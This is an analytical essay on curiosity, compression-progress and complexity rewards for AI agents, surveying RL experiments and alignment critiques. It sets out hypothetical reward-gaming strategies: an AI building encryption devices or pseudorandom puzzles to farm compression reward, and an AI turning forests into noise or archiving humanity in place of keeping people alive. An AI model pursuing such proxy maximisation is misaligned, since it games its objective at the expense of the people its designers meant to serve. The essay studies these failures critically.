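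An agent that wandered at random ended with an average error of 2.35, while the agent rewarded for prediction error ended with 7.11. Guessing 0.5 for every pixel would give an error of 7.07 (the square root of 50), so the curious agent's model had learned essentially nothing about the learnable half, which the agent had stopped visiting within a few thousand steps. When Bhaskara and Wang subtracted from the reward an estimate of the error that would remain after learning, the final error fell to 1.86, better than random wandering. They acknowledge that the open grid suits a random walk, but all their agents used the same kind of model and differed only in how they chose where to go. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the unmodified reward caused the failure.

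An agent that maximises prediction-error curiosity therefore need not explore. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) works out exactly which behaviour scores highest for a range of similar rewards.

### Changing only the bonus

Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested what curiosity and similar exploration bonuses add when everything else stays the same. Earlier papers had introduced new bonuses together with new network designs and longer training, so readers could not tell which change had raised the score. Ali Taïga and colleagues used one strong learning algorithm, Rainbow, on all 60 available Atari games. Their agents received the game score plus a bonus, so the study tested curiosity as an addition to the score, not as the whole objective.

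The agents without a bonus explored using epsilon-greedy, a method in which the agent usually takes the action it rates highest but sometimes takes a random one. The share of random actions fell from 100% to 1% early in training. Besides prediction-error curiosity, the bonuses included random network distillation, which rewards the agent for images unlike those it has seen before, and pseudo-counts, which estimate how often the agent has seen something similar. The table gives average scores after 200 million frames of play.

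| Bonus added to the game score | Montezuma's Revenge | Gravitar | Enduro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (epsilon-greedy) | 780 | 1,999 | 2,153 |
| Prediction-error curiosity | 2,796 | 1,333 | 32 |
| Random network distillation | 5,199 | 1,246 | 2,176 |
| Pseudo-counts | 5,028 | 1,442 | 2,185 |

Montezuma's Revenge is a platform game in which points are rare, and researchers had long used it to demonstrate new exploration methods. All the bonuses improved the score in that game, but curiosity helped least. Points are also rare in Gravitar, where every bonus lowered the score. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent with the curiosity bonus was scoring reasonably well after 50 million frames but then lost almost all its score.

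Across the 60 games, the final score with the curiosity bonus was higher than with epsilon-greedy alone in 22, lower in 36 and the same in two. Many of these differences are small, so the count does not show that curiosity usually does harm, but the gain on Montezuma's Revenge was unusual. Ali Taïga and colleagues had chosen the weight of each bonus for its results on that game, so the bonuses might have been too strong in other games. They chose new weights for two of the other bonuses using five different games, but the overall results were similar. Training for a billion frames did not give the bonuses an overall advantage either. They concluded that much of the apparent progress in exploration came from better learning algorithms and network designs.

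The quality of the learner may also explain why other researchers find larger benefits. Rainbow stores its past experience and replays more often the events it can learn most from, so it may need less encouragement to seek out rare events. In a side experiment with PPO, Burda and colleagues found that adding curiosity to the score helped in four of five Atari games with rare points. In one of these, Gravitar, the average rose from 999 to 1,165, but with three runs that difference could easily be chance. Rainbow scored higher than PPO in Gravitar both with and without curiosity, but it scored lower with curiosity than without it.

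Curiosity made a clearer difference in the small grid worlds that Kayal and colleagues used, again with PPO as the learner. In the larger of their rooms with a key and a locked door, PPO struggled without an intrinsic reward. With curiosity it solved the task, though more slowly than with a reward based on visit counts. When the agent received colour images instead of a simple encoding of the grid, curiosity failed in every room except an empty one. The benefit therefore depends on features that make the important events easy to pick out.

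Results in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) suggest that a simpler method can sometimes improve play as much as curiosity does. In Craftax, an open-ended game that requires long-term planning, PPO alone earned 9.3% of the maximum reward. Adding random network distillation, a novelty bonus, raised this only to 9.6%. Adding an entropy bonus instead, which rewards the agent for keeping its choice of actions varied, raised it to 11.7%, and using both bonuses also gave 11.7%. The novelty bonus is related to prediction-error curiosity but is not the same reward. Still, the result shows why curiosity should be compared with plain randomness as well as with no bonus.

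### Do curious agents play like people?

Matusch and colleagues measured how curiosity relates to both score and human play. They recorded seven kinds of agent in Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge, and five kinds in Minecraft, totalling 2.1 billion steps. The recordings let us compare agents trained on curiosity alone with agents trained on score alone. The figures below are points per step, averaged over an agent's whole training.

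| Training reward | Breakout | Seaquest | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 0.007 | 0.155 | 0.0003 |
| Curiosity alone | 0.070 | 0.179 | 0.0000 |
| Game score alone | 0.058 | 0.764 | 0.0003 |
| Curiosity and game score | 0.130 | 1.738 | 1.062 |

In Breakout, curiosity alone earned more points than training on the score. In Seaquest, a submarine game, it barely improved on random play, and in Montezuma's Revenge it earned nothing. Training on both curiosity and the score did best in all three. Each figure comes from one recording, so the exact gaps deserve little weight. Still, the contrast between Breakout and the other games supports the view that a curious agent scores well when the game happens to reward what it is doing.

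The main analysis asked which general quantities go together with good or human-like play. Matusch and colleagues calculated three for each agent: the variety of images it saw (input entropy), how much it learned about the rules of its environment (information gain), and how much its actions influenced the next image (a version of empowerment). They also measured how far the images an agent saw overlapped with those that human players saw. On a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none, the results were:

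| Quantity | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with game score |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Input entropy and information gain correlated more strongly with human similarity than the score itself, whose correlation was 0.67. Matusch and colleagues conclude that intrinsic objectives may suit designers who want agents to behave like human players.

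Their measure of similarity to people is narrower than it sounds. They shrank every image to an 8 by 8 grid with four shades and compared which of these coarse images appeared in the human and agent recordings. In Seaquest, the random agent was twice as similar to people as the agent trained on the score, even though the trained agent earned about five times as many points. So the measure mainly records where a player has been, and agents with varied experience can be expected to do well on it. The correlations also describe agents that had mostly trained on other rewards, and a quantity that rises with good play in those agents may not produce good play when an agent maximises it directly.

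Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, had both people and agents play a modified version of Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft in which players gather materials, make tools and defend themselves. Twenty-four adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 played for up to 20 minutes, with no score on the screen or instructions about what to achieve. The researchers trained two kinds of agent on intrinsic rewards, one for crossing into unfamiliar territory and one for reaching varied states. A third kind received a task reward for achievements in the game and for keeping its health up.

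Adults did better than both intrinsically motivated agents on all five measures of exploration, including how much of the map they visited and how many different achievements they reached. The agents needed more than a hundred times as many steps as people to reach similar levels. The agent with the task reward beat the intrinsically motivated ones on most measures, but it had an advantage because several measures counted the same achievements it was rewarded for.

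Human players who explored more successfully also had higher entropy and empowerment, but not higher information gain. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that a player can gain a lot of information by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions do nothing. This counts against the idea that rewarding an agent for learning about the world is enough to make it explore well.

People also brought prior knowledge, and perhaps their own goals, to the game. More than half of the adults and about three-quarters of the children had played Minecraft before. Among children who talked to themselves as they played, those who more often mentioned a goal, such as needing meat or wanting to get to a tree, tended to reach more achievements. That correlation was 0.8, but it rests on ten children, and Lidayan and colleagues call their analysis of speech preliminary. Still, a person exploring without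 an external reward may be pursuing their own goals and using what they already know, so human exploration is weak evidence for what curiosity alone would produce in a machine.

### The part that curiosity earned

Researchers still use curiosity in harder games, but as one part of a larger system. Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GameBoyWorlds*, write that curiosity alone cannot complete the Game Boy games in their benchmark, which are much more complex than Atari games. They reward an agent for reaching screens that look different from those it has seen, but the agent often learns a single route to one striking change, such as entering a new map. To find more, they train new agents that get no reward for screens earlier agents found. A model that can read images and text then turns the most unusual stretches of play into written guides for another agent. The guides improved task completion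 by up to 22% on some games and reduced it by 30% in the worst case.

Here the system uses curiosity to find events worth examining and other components to decide what to do with them. The earlier experiments support a similar division of credit. Curiosity rewarded Burda and colleagues' agents for hitting balls, entering new levels and searching a maze whose goal they would otherwise never have found. Agents that sought novelty scored points because the games placed novelty where the points were, and they avoided dying because death returned them to a place they already knew. We cannot tell from Burda and colleagues' 75% figure how many of the successes needed curiosity, because there was no comparison run with the same learner and games but a different reward.

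## What does a reward for compression progress pay for most?

Prediction-error curiosity keeps rewarding an agent for watching random events, because learning can't make them predictable. Compression progress avoids this problem by rewarding the agent only when it finds a better way to encode its past experience. But critics have argued that an AI might get far more reward by having data scrambled and unscrambled than by doing science. Whether that would work depends on how progress is defined.

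### The definition

The appendix to *Driven by Compression Progress* describes an agent that stores everything it observes and does. One program, the compressor, looks for ways to encode this history in fewer bits, and another, the controller, chooses the agent's actions. In its simplest form, the reward that Schmidhuber gives the controller is

*r*(*t* + 1) = *C*(*p*(*t*), *h*) − *C*(*p*(*t* + 1), *h*)

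Here *p*(*t*) is the old compressor, *p*(*t* + 1) is the new one, *h* is the whole history up to time *t* + 1, and *C* is the number of bits a compressor needs to encode that history. Schmidhuber stresses that one has to test both compressors on the same data. A new observation makes the history longer for both, so it produces no reward unless the compressor improves.

Suppose a robot watches a lamp that alternates between on and off, and stores 1,000 observations at one bit each. Its compressor then learns to write "on, off, 500 times" in 40 bits, and the robot receives a reward of 960. If it keeps watching, the old and new versions of its compressor both need about 40 bits, so the reward is zero. If the lamp had flickered at random, every compressor would have needed about 1,000 bits, and the robot would never have received a reward.

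What counts as noise depends on the compressor. Schmidhuber gives the example of the digits of π, which look random to a program that only learns which digits tend to follow which. Such a program can never predict the digits better than by guessing, so it gets no reward. A compressor that searches through possible programs could find the short rule that generates every digit, and would get a large reward.

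### Songs, jokes and juggling

Schmidhuber uses the rise and fall of this reward to explain taste. People get little reward from a song they have just heard ten times, because they can predict it, or from one with completely unfamiliar rhythm and harmony, because they cannot find its pattern. They should choose a song just unfamiliar enough to contain a pattern they can learn quickly. He suggests that Schönberg's twelve-tone music is less popular than some pop songs because most listeners find its structure harder to detect, and says that people who have studied this music tend to like it more.

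On his account, a joke combines familiar ideas that turn out to have something in common, so the listener can describe them more briefly together than separately. He also remembers grinning whenever he got better at juggling three balls. To test the theory, he proposes asking people to rate their enjoyment while they learn a pattern. Enjoyment should peak when their predictions are improving fastest, and vanish when the predictions become perfect or stop improving.

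Schmidhuber presented these ideas in 2009 at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. A blogger reporting live for The New Atlantis (2009) was not convinced that compression explains art. The blogger wrote that simple fractal equations may lie behind a Jackson Pollock painting, but that people are in awe of the painting, not the equations.

### A device that encrypts zeros

Yudkowsky raised a different objection in the questions after the talk. According to Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, Schmidhuber had proposed gains in the compression of sensory data as the best and most moral goal for an AI. He expected this goal to motivate science and art. Yudkowsky replied that it would instead motivate the AI to build devices that encrypt very regular data and then reveal the key. One cycle might go as follows:

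1. The device chooses a random key of 128 bits.
2. It uses the key to encrypt a million zeros and shows the AI the result. Without the key, the AI cannot tell this from noise, so it stores all 1,000,000 bits.
3. The device shows the AI the key.
4. The AI replaces the stored data with the key and a short instruction to encrypt a million zeros with it.

The AI now needs 128 bits instead of 1,000,000, a saving of 999,872 bits if we ignore the short instruction. The device can then choose another key and repeat the cycle. A scientific discovery that saved a billion bits would earn about as much reward as a thousand cycles, but the AI can make that discovery only once, while it can run the device for as long as it has energy.

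Arbital calls this kind of mistake an unforeseen maximum. A designer considers several things an AI might do and sees that the one scoring highest on the proposed goal is also good by the designer's standards. The designer concludes that an AI with this goal would behave well. But the AI has options the designer did not think of, and one of them scores higher on the goal while being much worse by those standards. Arbital suggests that Schmidhuber overlooked the device because it is strange and he would not have wanted it. Biologists who expected beetles to limit their numbers by laying fewer eggs would have overlooked cannibalism in the same way. Testing may not reveal the mistake, because an AI under development may not yet be able to build such a device.

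The objection counts against both a theory of taste and a goal for an AI, but for different reasons. If saved bits were all that people enjoyed, they would enjoy watching encryption keys appear, and few would. An AI built to maximise saved bits would seek out those keys anyway. The New Atlantis says the talk presented a theory of intelligence, science and art, and doesn't mention a moral goal for AI, so Arbital's account may overstate Schmidhuber's claim.

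In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, an interview on an AI safety forum, Schmidhuber says that all attempts to ensure that every AI is provably friendly "seem doomed". He expects users to give powerful AIs many different goals, often in conflict with human ones, and says that whichever AIs survive will define in hindsight which values were good. He does not discuss the device there, but these views are hard to reconcile with the idea that one formula would make AI safe.

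### Does the exact definition reward the device?

The figure of 999,872 bits is the difference between the AI's storage before and after it sees the key. Schmidhuber's formula instead compares two compressors on the same history, which includes the key once the device has revealed it. The reward therefore depends on how well the old compressor can use the key.

Suppose the old compressor already tries every key it has seen on any data that looks random. When the key arrives, this compressor can compress the million bits into a short code without having improved. The new compressor does no better, so the reward is zero. This fits Schmidhuber's 2010 version of the theory, which rewards improvements in the agent's model that are "due to the learning algorithm".

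A compressor that has not encountered this encryption method before needs 1,000,128 bits to store the scrambled data and the key. After it learns to decrypt the data, it needs to store only the key and a short decryption program, so the AI receives a reward of nearly a million. But it can use the same skill in the next cycle, so the AI receives no reward for the second key.

Other parts of the theory support Yudkowsky. Schmidhuber suggests measuring a compressor by its own length, and describes it as a program that can reproduce the agent's whole history. Taken literally, this makes the compressor a specific encoding of one history rather than a general skill. Each new key then allows a shorter program, and the AI receives nearly a million bits of reward in every cycle.

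*Coherence Progress*, a later paper by Schaul, Pape and colleagues including Schmidhuber, divides compression progress into two parts. Learning progress is the number of bits saved by changing the compressor, and needs no new data. Coherence progress measures how closely a new observation is related to earlier ones, using a fixed compressor. To compare two pieces of data, the paper adds the bits needed to encode each one separately and subtracts the bits needed to encode both together. For a compressor that can decrypt, the scrambled stream takes a million bits alone, the key takes 128, and the two together take about 128, so the difference is about a million bits. The full measure averages such comparisons over different ways of dividing the history, but the key would still earn a large reward.

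| What counts as progress | Reward in the first cycle | Reward in later cycles |
|---|---|---|
| A better compressor, when the old one could already use revealed keys | 0 | 0 |
| A better compressor, when the old one has to learn to decrypt | Nearly 1,000,000 bits | About 0 |
| Any shorter program that reproduces the history | Nearly 1,000,000 bits | Nearly 1,000,000 bits each |
| A new observation that is closely related to earlier ones | Large | Large |

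Under the strictest reading of Schmidhuber's definition, therefore, the device Yudkowsky described would not keep producing reward, because a compressor that keeps what it has learned is rewarded at most once for learning to decrypt. Yudkowsky's broader point still holds, because the AI could build a device that sets puzzles, each with a new pattern that the compressor has to learn from examples. Solving such a puzzle improves the compressor, even if the pattern is arbitrary and has nothing to do with the outside world.

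The AI could also get more reward from each puzzle by attaching more data to it. If it learns a pattern after storing a thousand bits, it can save at most a thousand, but if it stores a billion first, it can save nearly a billion. The formula therefore gives the controller an incentive to delay discoveries. The controller cannot stop the compressor from learning, but it can arrange to see the decisive clue last, whereas a scientist who wanted to understand something would look at it first.

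Whether puzzles the AI makes for itself would score higher than science depends on how fast the compressor learns, how much data the AI can store, and how many compressible patterns remain to be found in nature. But the AI can choose the difficulty and size of its own puzzles, which it can't do with the patterns in nature. Anyone who claims that science maximizes this objective would have to show that no such puzzle scores higher.

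### Rayhawk's pseudorandom numbers

In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, Looks (2010) credits Steve Rayhawk with a closely related objection. A pseudorandom number generator is a program that turns a short random number, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. In Rayhawk's thought experiment, a seed of *n* bits produces a sequence of 2ⁿ bits. With a 30-bit seed, the agent stores about 1.07 billion bits, then looks up the seed and needs to keep only those 30 bits and the generator's code. Longer seeds increase the saving without limit, and Looks remarks that most people would find this kind of progress very uninteresting.

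*Looks* then discusses when the definition would reward looking up the seed. If only a program's length counts, and not its running time, the agent can already describe the sequence briefly without the seed. It stores the beginning of the sequence and a program that tries every possible seed until one reproduces that beginning. Looking up the seed then doesn't make the description any shorter.

Schmidhuber also offers a measure that counts running time, with each halving worth one bit. Looks calculates that an *n*-bit seed could then save at most about log *n* bits, or roughly five for a 30-bit seed. The same reasoning applies to Yudkowsky's device, since the AI could describe the scrambled data with a program that tries every key.

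The AI would still have to run that program. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible 128-bit keys, so a machine testing a billion billion per second would take about 11 trillion years to try them all. Looks concludes that the problem remains for agents with limited computing power, the kind the theory is meant for.

An agent without such limits would avoid the problem, but on the strict definition it would also receive no reward for anything, including science and art. Schaul and colleagues point out that an ideal compressor, which always finds the shortest possible program, can make no learning progress. The objective therefore works only for a compressor that still has something to learn, and what it rewards depends partly on the compressor the designer chooses.

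### Repairs that bring people back in

Penalizing the agent for every bit it adds to storage, as well as rewarding it for every bit it saves, would remove the gain from Yudkowsky's device but discourage observation in general. With the device, the AI would lose 1,000,000 units of reward when the scrambled stream arrived and regain 999,872 when the key did, for a net loss of 128 per cycle. For every observation, the penalty for storing it would be at least as large as the reward the agent could later get by compressing it. If we ignore discounting, the best policy would be to observe as little as possible, so the agent would sit in the dark, which compression progress was supposed to make boring.

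Looks proposes giving different data different weights, so that progress on books or images of human faces would earn a reward but progress on pseudorandom sequences would not. He calls this version "somewhat less elegant, but perhaps more practical". He also thinks it describes people better, since their interest in faces and relationships suggests that they care what they are compressing. He thinks even music and mathematics matter to people because of their connection with bodily experience.

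The weights would have to apply to the right thing. If the device encrypted a library of books instead of zeros, and ordinary compression shrank text to a quarter of its size, a million bits of scrambled text would shrink to about 250,128 bits once the AI had the key. Whether the AI earned a reward for this would depend on whether the weight applied to the scrambled stream or to the books inside it. Arbital warns that after a designer rules out one bad option, the AI's next-best option is often similar.

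Someone has to choose the weights. An AI that learned about human faces because its designer gave them a high weight would be following the designer's judgement, not just a general drive to compress. The same is true when a language model supplies the judgement. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) discusses OMNI, a framework that uses language models to decide what is interesting, on the grounds that these models have learned human ideas of what is worthwhile from their training text. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that this works in practice, but argue that what a person would want to learn next may not be what helps an AI to learn.

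Looks has a second reason to doubt that people simply maximise compression progress. People tend to discount future rewards hyperbolically, so a reward *r* that arrives in *t* days is worth about *r*/(1 + *t*) to them now. On day zero, someone would prefer a reward of 15 on day eleven (worth 1.25) to a reward of 10 on day ten (worth 0.91). When day ten comes, the smaller reward is worth 10 and the larger one only 7.5, so they change their mind. A viewer with these preferences may take the quickest pleasures from a painting and miss some of what it offers. Looks suggests that people therefore prefer art that makes them discover its patterns gradually, even if it offers less compression progress in total.

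### Rewards for learning in practice

No practical agent searches all possible programs for the shortest encoding of its experience, so researchers use approximations. Schmidhuber describes several of his own. In one from 1991, a second network learned to predict how much the agent's main predictor would change. Noise kept causing errors in the main predictor but had little lasting effect on it. The second network could learn this, so the agent had no reason to keep watching noise.

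A version from 1995 measured how far an observation changed the agent's beliefs. Suppose an agent thinks a coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. The first toss shows which it is and gives the agent one bit of information, and later tosses give it none. If the agent already knows that the coin is fair, it learns nothing about the coin from any toss, even though it can never predict the result. Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi later called the same measure Bayesian surprise and found that it explained some patterns of human visual attention better than certain earlier approaches.

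In 1997 Schmidhuber built a system of two programs that proposed experiments and bet against each other on the results. The winner of each bet took the loser's stake, so each program did best by finding regularities that the other had not yet learned. He reports that curiosity rewards sped up the collection of task rewards in his experiments. This result supports the claim that such rewards help an agent learn a task, but it does not show what an agent would do if compression progress were its only goal.

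Bhaskara and Wang's grid world tests the defence against noise more directly, because their corrected reward comes close to rewarding learning progress. With that reward, the agent learned the predictable half of the grid far better than it did with plain prediction error. But the grid contained only fixed patterns and random ones, and nothing that could hide a pattern and reveal it later.

Schaul and colleagues tested coherence progress on Wikipedia. They started with the article on humans and repeatedly added the article that increased coherence most, choosing from 50 articles on animals, an empty article and a scrambled one. The method picked the chimpanzee, the hippopotamus, the jaguar and the leopard next, and never picked the empty or scrambled article. In another test, they gave it five articles on films, then ten on animals. New film articles scored higher than new animal articles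 at first, but the two scored about the same once it had been given a few animal articles.

These choices look sensible, and Schaul and colleagues argue that they are comparable with human judgements, but they did not ask people to rate the same articles. They also chose the list, which did not include an encrypted stream with its key. A method that ranks an article on chimpanzees above scrambled text might still rank such a stream and its key above both.

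### When progress predicts more progress

Learning progress is hard to use as a guide because an agent can measure it only after it has learned. Schmidhuber and Herrmann, in *Position*, define interestingness as the compression progress an agent can expect from further engagement with something. In a more technical 2026 paper, they examine when past progress is a good sign of future progress.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider the shortest program that can produce some data within a given number of steps. Raising that limit sometimes allows a shorter program, and each drop in length is a breakthrough. They call the gap since the last breakthrough the stagnation length and measure it in bits, on a scale where each extra bit means an enormous increase in running time. They prove that the chance of another breakthrough roughly halves with each additional bit of stagnation, apart from a correction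 that depends on the length of the data. Ten more bits without progress therefore cut the chance about a thousandfold.

The result depends on which data the agent is likely to meet. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare a world in which a monkey types data at random with one in which the monkey types programs that produce the data. The halving rule holds in both, but programs tend to produce more structured data, so the agent can expect more progress in the second world. If the current encoding is 41 bits above the point on the scale that the agent has reached, their formulas make another breakthrough about 40 times as likely in the second world as in the first, and expected progress about 410 times as large. If slow programs are also unlikely, expected future progress is close to zero.

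The proofs involve running times that no physical computer could reach, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber also ran every short program in three very simple computing systems, each for up to 100,000 steps. That came to about 120 million programs in one system, 34 million in another and 2.3 billion in the third. In all three, the average remaining progress shrank as the time since the last breakthrough grew. They trained no agent, and the programs were tiny. They expect that in domains such as biology or weather, where one discovery often leads to the next, a long record of progress would be a better sign of further progress than it is in their models.

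They advise an agent deciding where to spend its effort to choose whatever produced a breakthrough most recently. They contrast this with methods in robotics and, more recently, in language-model agents, which often give most weight to the size of the latest progress. The earlier systems they list as using learning progress include one from Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner's 2007 work in developmental robotics.

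Encrypted data does not fit the theory well. Herrmann and Schmidhuber assume that a well-calibrated learner stays close to the shortest encoding available for its computing time. A program that contains the key can produce the scrambled stream quickly, so by their measure the stream is simple from the start, but an AI without the key has no practical way to find that program. It needs a million bits to encode the stream until the device reveals the key, so its breakthrough comes much later than the theory predicts. If the AI is rewarded for every shorter encoding and follows the advice to go where the latest breakthrough occurred, it would return to the device after every cycle.

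## Would an AI that seeks complexity or interest keep people around?

An AI that maximised complexity would not necessarily protect living things, because "complexity" can mean several different quantities. Most people would call a forest more complex than a crystal or a screen of static, but static scores highest on two of the best-known measures. Musk's argument that a curious AI would keep people because they are interesting has a similar problem, because he hasn't said how the AI would measure interest.

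### Four measures and three objects

Suppose a computer holds million-bit descriptions of a crystal, a block of random noise and a living forest. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, 2014) compares several ways of scoring such objects.

Shannon entropy measures how uncertain the outcome of a process is. If *p* is the probability of each possible outcome, the entropy is

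*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

with the sum running over all outcomes. A million tosses of a fair coin have an entropy of a million bits, the highest possible for a string of that length. A process that always makes the same crystal has an entropy of zero, and one that grows forests falls somewhere in between.

Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs an object, so it applies to a single object instead of a process. A program can print the crystal by repeating one small pattern, so a few hundred bits may be enough. Noise has no pattern to exploit, so the program has to contain nearly all of the million bits. The forest again falls in between, because its leaves resemble one another but differ in detail. An AI that maximised either of these quantities would have a reason to replace the forest with noise.

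Aaronson and colleagues argue that a real measure of complexity should be low for random objects as well as simple ones. Logical depth meets this requirement by measuring how long the shortest programs that produce an object, or programs nearly as short, take to run. Such programs can print the crystal and the noise quickly, so both have low depth. The forest may be deep, if every short program for it has to retrace something like billions of years of evolution, but nobody knows how to calculate its depth. Aaronson and colleagues also point out that some short, fast programs produce very intricate patterns, so people may not mean a long running time when they call something complex.

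Sophistication is the length of the patterned part of an object's description, leaving out the random part. A program lists a set of similar objects, and a number picks out the object from that set. Together they must be about as short as the object's shortest description, and the sophistication is the length of the shortest program that meets this condition. Noise has low sophistication because the set can be "all strings of a million bits", which takes very few bits to specify. Effective complexity, a similar idea from the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, is the length of a description of an object's regularities.

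A forest may have low sophistication even though it seems full of regularities. Aaronson and colleagues show that a short program that makes random choices will almost certainly produce an unsophisticated object, because the program gives a short description of a set in which that object is typical. If simple physical laws, a simple early universe and chance produced the forest, the same reasoning applies to it. Highly sophisticated strings exist, but the only known way to make one is an exotic mathematical construction.

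| Measure | Crystal | Random noise | Living forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | 0 | 1,000,000 bits, the maximum | In between |
| Kolmogorov complexity | A few hundred bits | About 1,000,000 bits, close to the maximum | In between |
| Logical depth | Low | Low | Perhaps high |
| Sophistication | Low | Low | Perhaps low |

Only logical depth gives the forest much chance of beating the other two objects, but an AI could make other deep objects. The forum post *Proposal* describes one, a string in which each digit records the answer to a logic puzzle from a long list. Solving a puzzle means determining whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a set of conditions, and the hard ones can take an enormous amount of computation. An AI that maximised depth would therefore have a reason to turn the forest into computer memory and fill it with these answers.

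### Coffee, cream and the choice of detail

Aaronson and colleagues tried to measure the middle ground between order and randomness in a simulated cup of coffee. They represented the cup as a square grid that started with cream filling the top half and coffee filling the bottom half. At each step, the program swapped one cream particle with a neighbouring coffee particle. The cup looks simple at the start and again when the liquids have fully mixed, but partway through it contains tendrils of cream.

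To measure this, the researchers blurred the picture by replacing each cell with the average of the small square around it. They then sorted the averages into mostly coffee, mostly cream or mixed, compressed the result and recorded the file size. In a square of nine cells, for example, five cream cells give an average of 0.56, which counts as mixed. As the liquids mixed, the compressed size of the blurred picture rose and then fell, as the researchers had predicted. The compressed size of the original picture, their estimate of entropy, kept rising.

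The rise and fall in complexity depends on the amount of blurring. Without blurring, the two measurements would be nearly the same, and the fully mixed cup would score highest. If each average covered the whole cup, every stage would look equally mixed and complexity would never rise.

The result also depends on how cells are sorted into categories. In a second simulation, cream particles moved independently and could share a cell. With three categories, this cup also seemed to become complex and then simple again. But some rows lay on the border between two categories, so tiny random differences switched cells between them and made the file larger. The researchers then used seven categories and smoothed out small differences within each row. The peak in file size nearly disappeared for the independent particles but remained for the particles that swapped places.

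A proof supports the second result for independent particles. If the averages cover large enough squares, one can calculate almost the whole blurred picture from the cup's width and the number of steps. For a cup 100 cells wide after 10,000 steps, those two numbers take only about 20 bits, and the program that does the calculation has a fixed length. The apparent complexity in the first measurement came from the researchers' categories.

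Aaronson and colleagues defend blurring on the physical grounds that particles affect their neighbours and large features are easier to observe than small ones. But they accept that their measure relies on human intuition about what is complex. Someone who builds the measure into an AI has to choose the level of detail, and a level that makes forests score well may reflect what human eyes can see.

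Even if complexity were measured at the right level of detail, forests would not score highest. An AI could fill the cup with random blocks of pure coffee and pure cream, each a little larger than the squares used for averaging. The blocks would be just noise at a larger scale, but they would survive the averaging, and the blurred picture would be hard to compress. In the simulations, the highest complexity that mixing produced grew in proportion to the cup's width. The number of random blocks grows with the cup's area, so in a large enough cup the blocks would score higher than mixing.

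Another measure in the study avoids blurring by counting how many bits a region's past gives about its future. Static that changes completely at every moment scores low. But if only one particle moves at a time in a fully mixed cup, the random pattern barely changes, so its past predicts its future very well. An AI maximising this measure could fill the universe with noise and hold it nearly still.

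### Logical depth relative to human history

The author of *Proposal* saw that depth alone would not protect people. An omnipotent machine could increase *D*(*u*), the logical depth of the future universe *u*, by turning people into better computers. The author wanted the future to be a continuation of human history, and so added *D*(*u*/*h*), the depth of the same future for a computer that already has a description *h* of humanity. The machine would maximise

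*f*(*u*) = *D*(*u*/*h*) / *D*(*u*)

This formula rewards the opposite of what the author wanted. If human history makes the future quicker to compute, *D*(*u*/*h*) is smaller than *D*(*u*) and the score falls. If human history makes no difference, the two depths are equal and the score is 1, which the author believed was the maximum, yet a universe of identical crystals would also score about 1.

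A commenter argued that the machine could do even better by using random details from the human record as a key to encrypt the result of a long computation. Without the record, the encrypted result looks like noise and is shallow. With the record, it has a much shorter description that takes a long time to run, so its relative depth is high and the ratio can far exceed 1. The author replied that humanity is deep, not random. But a detailed description of humanity would surely also contain plenty of random detail, and the machine needs only enough for a key.

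After several attempts at a repair, the author reversed the idea. The follow-up post, *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*, proposes

*g*(*u*) = *D*(*u*) − *D*(*u*/*h*)

which is the computing time saved by starting from humanity. Here *h* might include human DNA, brains, culture, technology and perhaps the whole of recorded history. The author compares a future in which human life continues with one in which crystal structures cover the Earth and produce self-copying machines. If both have the same depth, the human future scores higher, because someone who knows *h* has a head start in computing it.

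The comparison leaves out futures that keep the information about people without keeping the people. In the comments on the first post, the author argued that knowing *h* can save at most roughly *D*(*h*), which limits how large the new formula's value can be.

| Future | *D*(*u*) | *D*(*u*/*h*) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human history continues | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |
| Crystals unrelated to humanity | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
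| An archive of *h* and nothing else | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| The contents of *h*, scrambled repeatedly | 5,000 | 4,400 | 600 |

A sealed archive reaches the ceiling as easily as a living civilisation, so the objective gives the machine no reason to choose the civilisation. The last row comes from a commenter who concluded that the machine would scramble *h* repeatedly and fill the universe with the result. The author answered that repeating a single scrambled copy would limit the depth of the universe, and the commenter replied that the machine would keep scrambling instead. Neither of them said that this future would require living people.

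Another commenter thought that the undefined *h* was "doing almost all of the work", and asked why programmers who could describe humanity well enough to supply *h* wouldn't just tell the machine to keep *h* in existence. The author replied that nobody can yet specify what is essential about humanity, so it is easier to include everything that might matter. The commenter pointed out that a direct instruction could use the same broad description, and would avoid the risk of the machine concentrating on some part of *h* that doesn't matter. Any protection the proposal offers therefore comes from its reference to human history, and applies to a description of humanity.

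The author's reply to Yudkowsky's argument against short goals has the same weakness. The author argued that *h* contains human values somewhere because it contains everything about humans. But a machine can preserve a record of values without acting on them, as a museum can preserve the records of a religion that nobody there practises.

The two sides also disagreed about how hard it would be for the formula to keep humanity alive. One commenter asked why the formula would prefer a future in which he didn't stub his toe. The author replied that the aim was only to keep humanity alive, and that humanity already survives, whereas people stub their toes all the time. The commenter answered that the toe example requires ranking two outcomes, but survival requires ranking humanity above everything a powerful machine might invent. The commenter is right if the machine is omnipotent, because people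 survive today in a world where nothing is searching for a higher-scoring use of their atoms.

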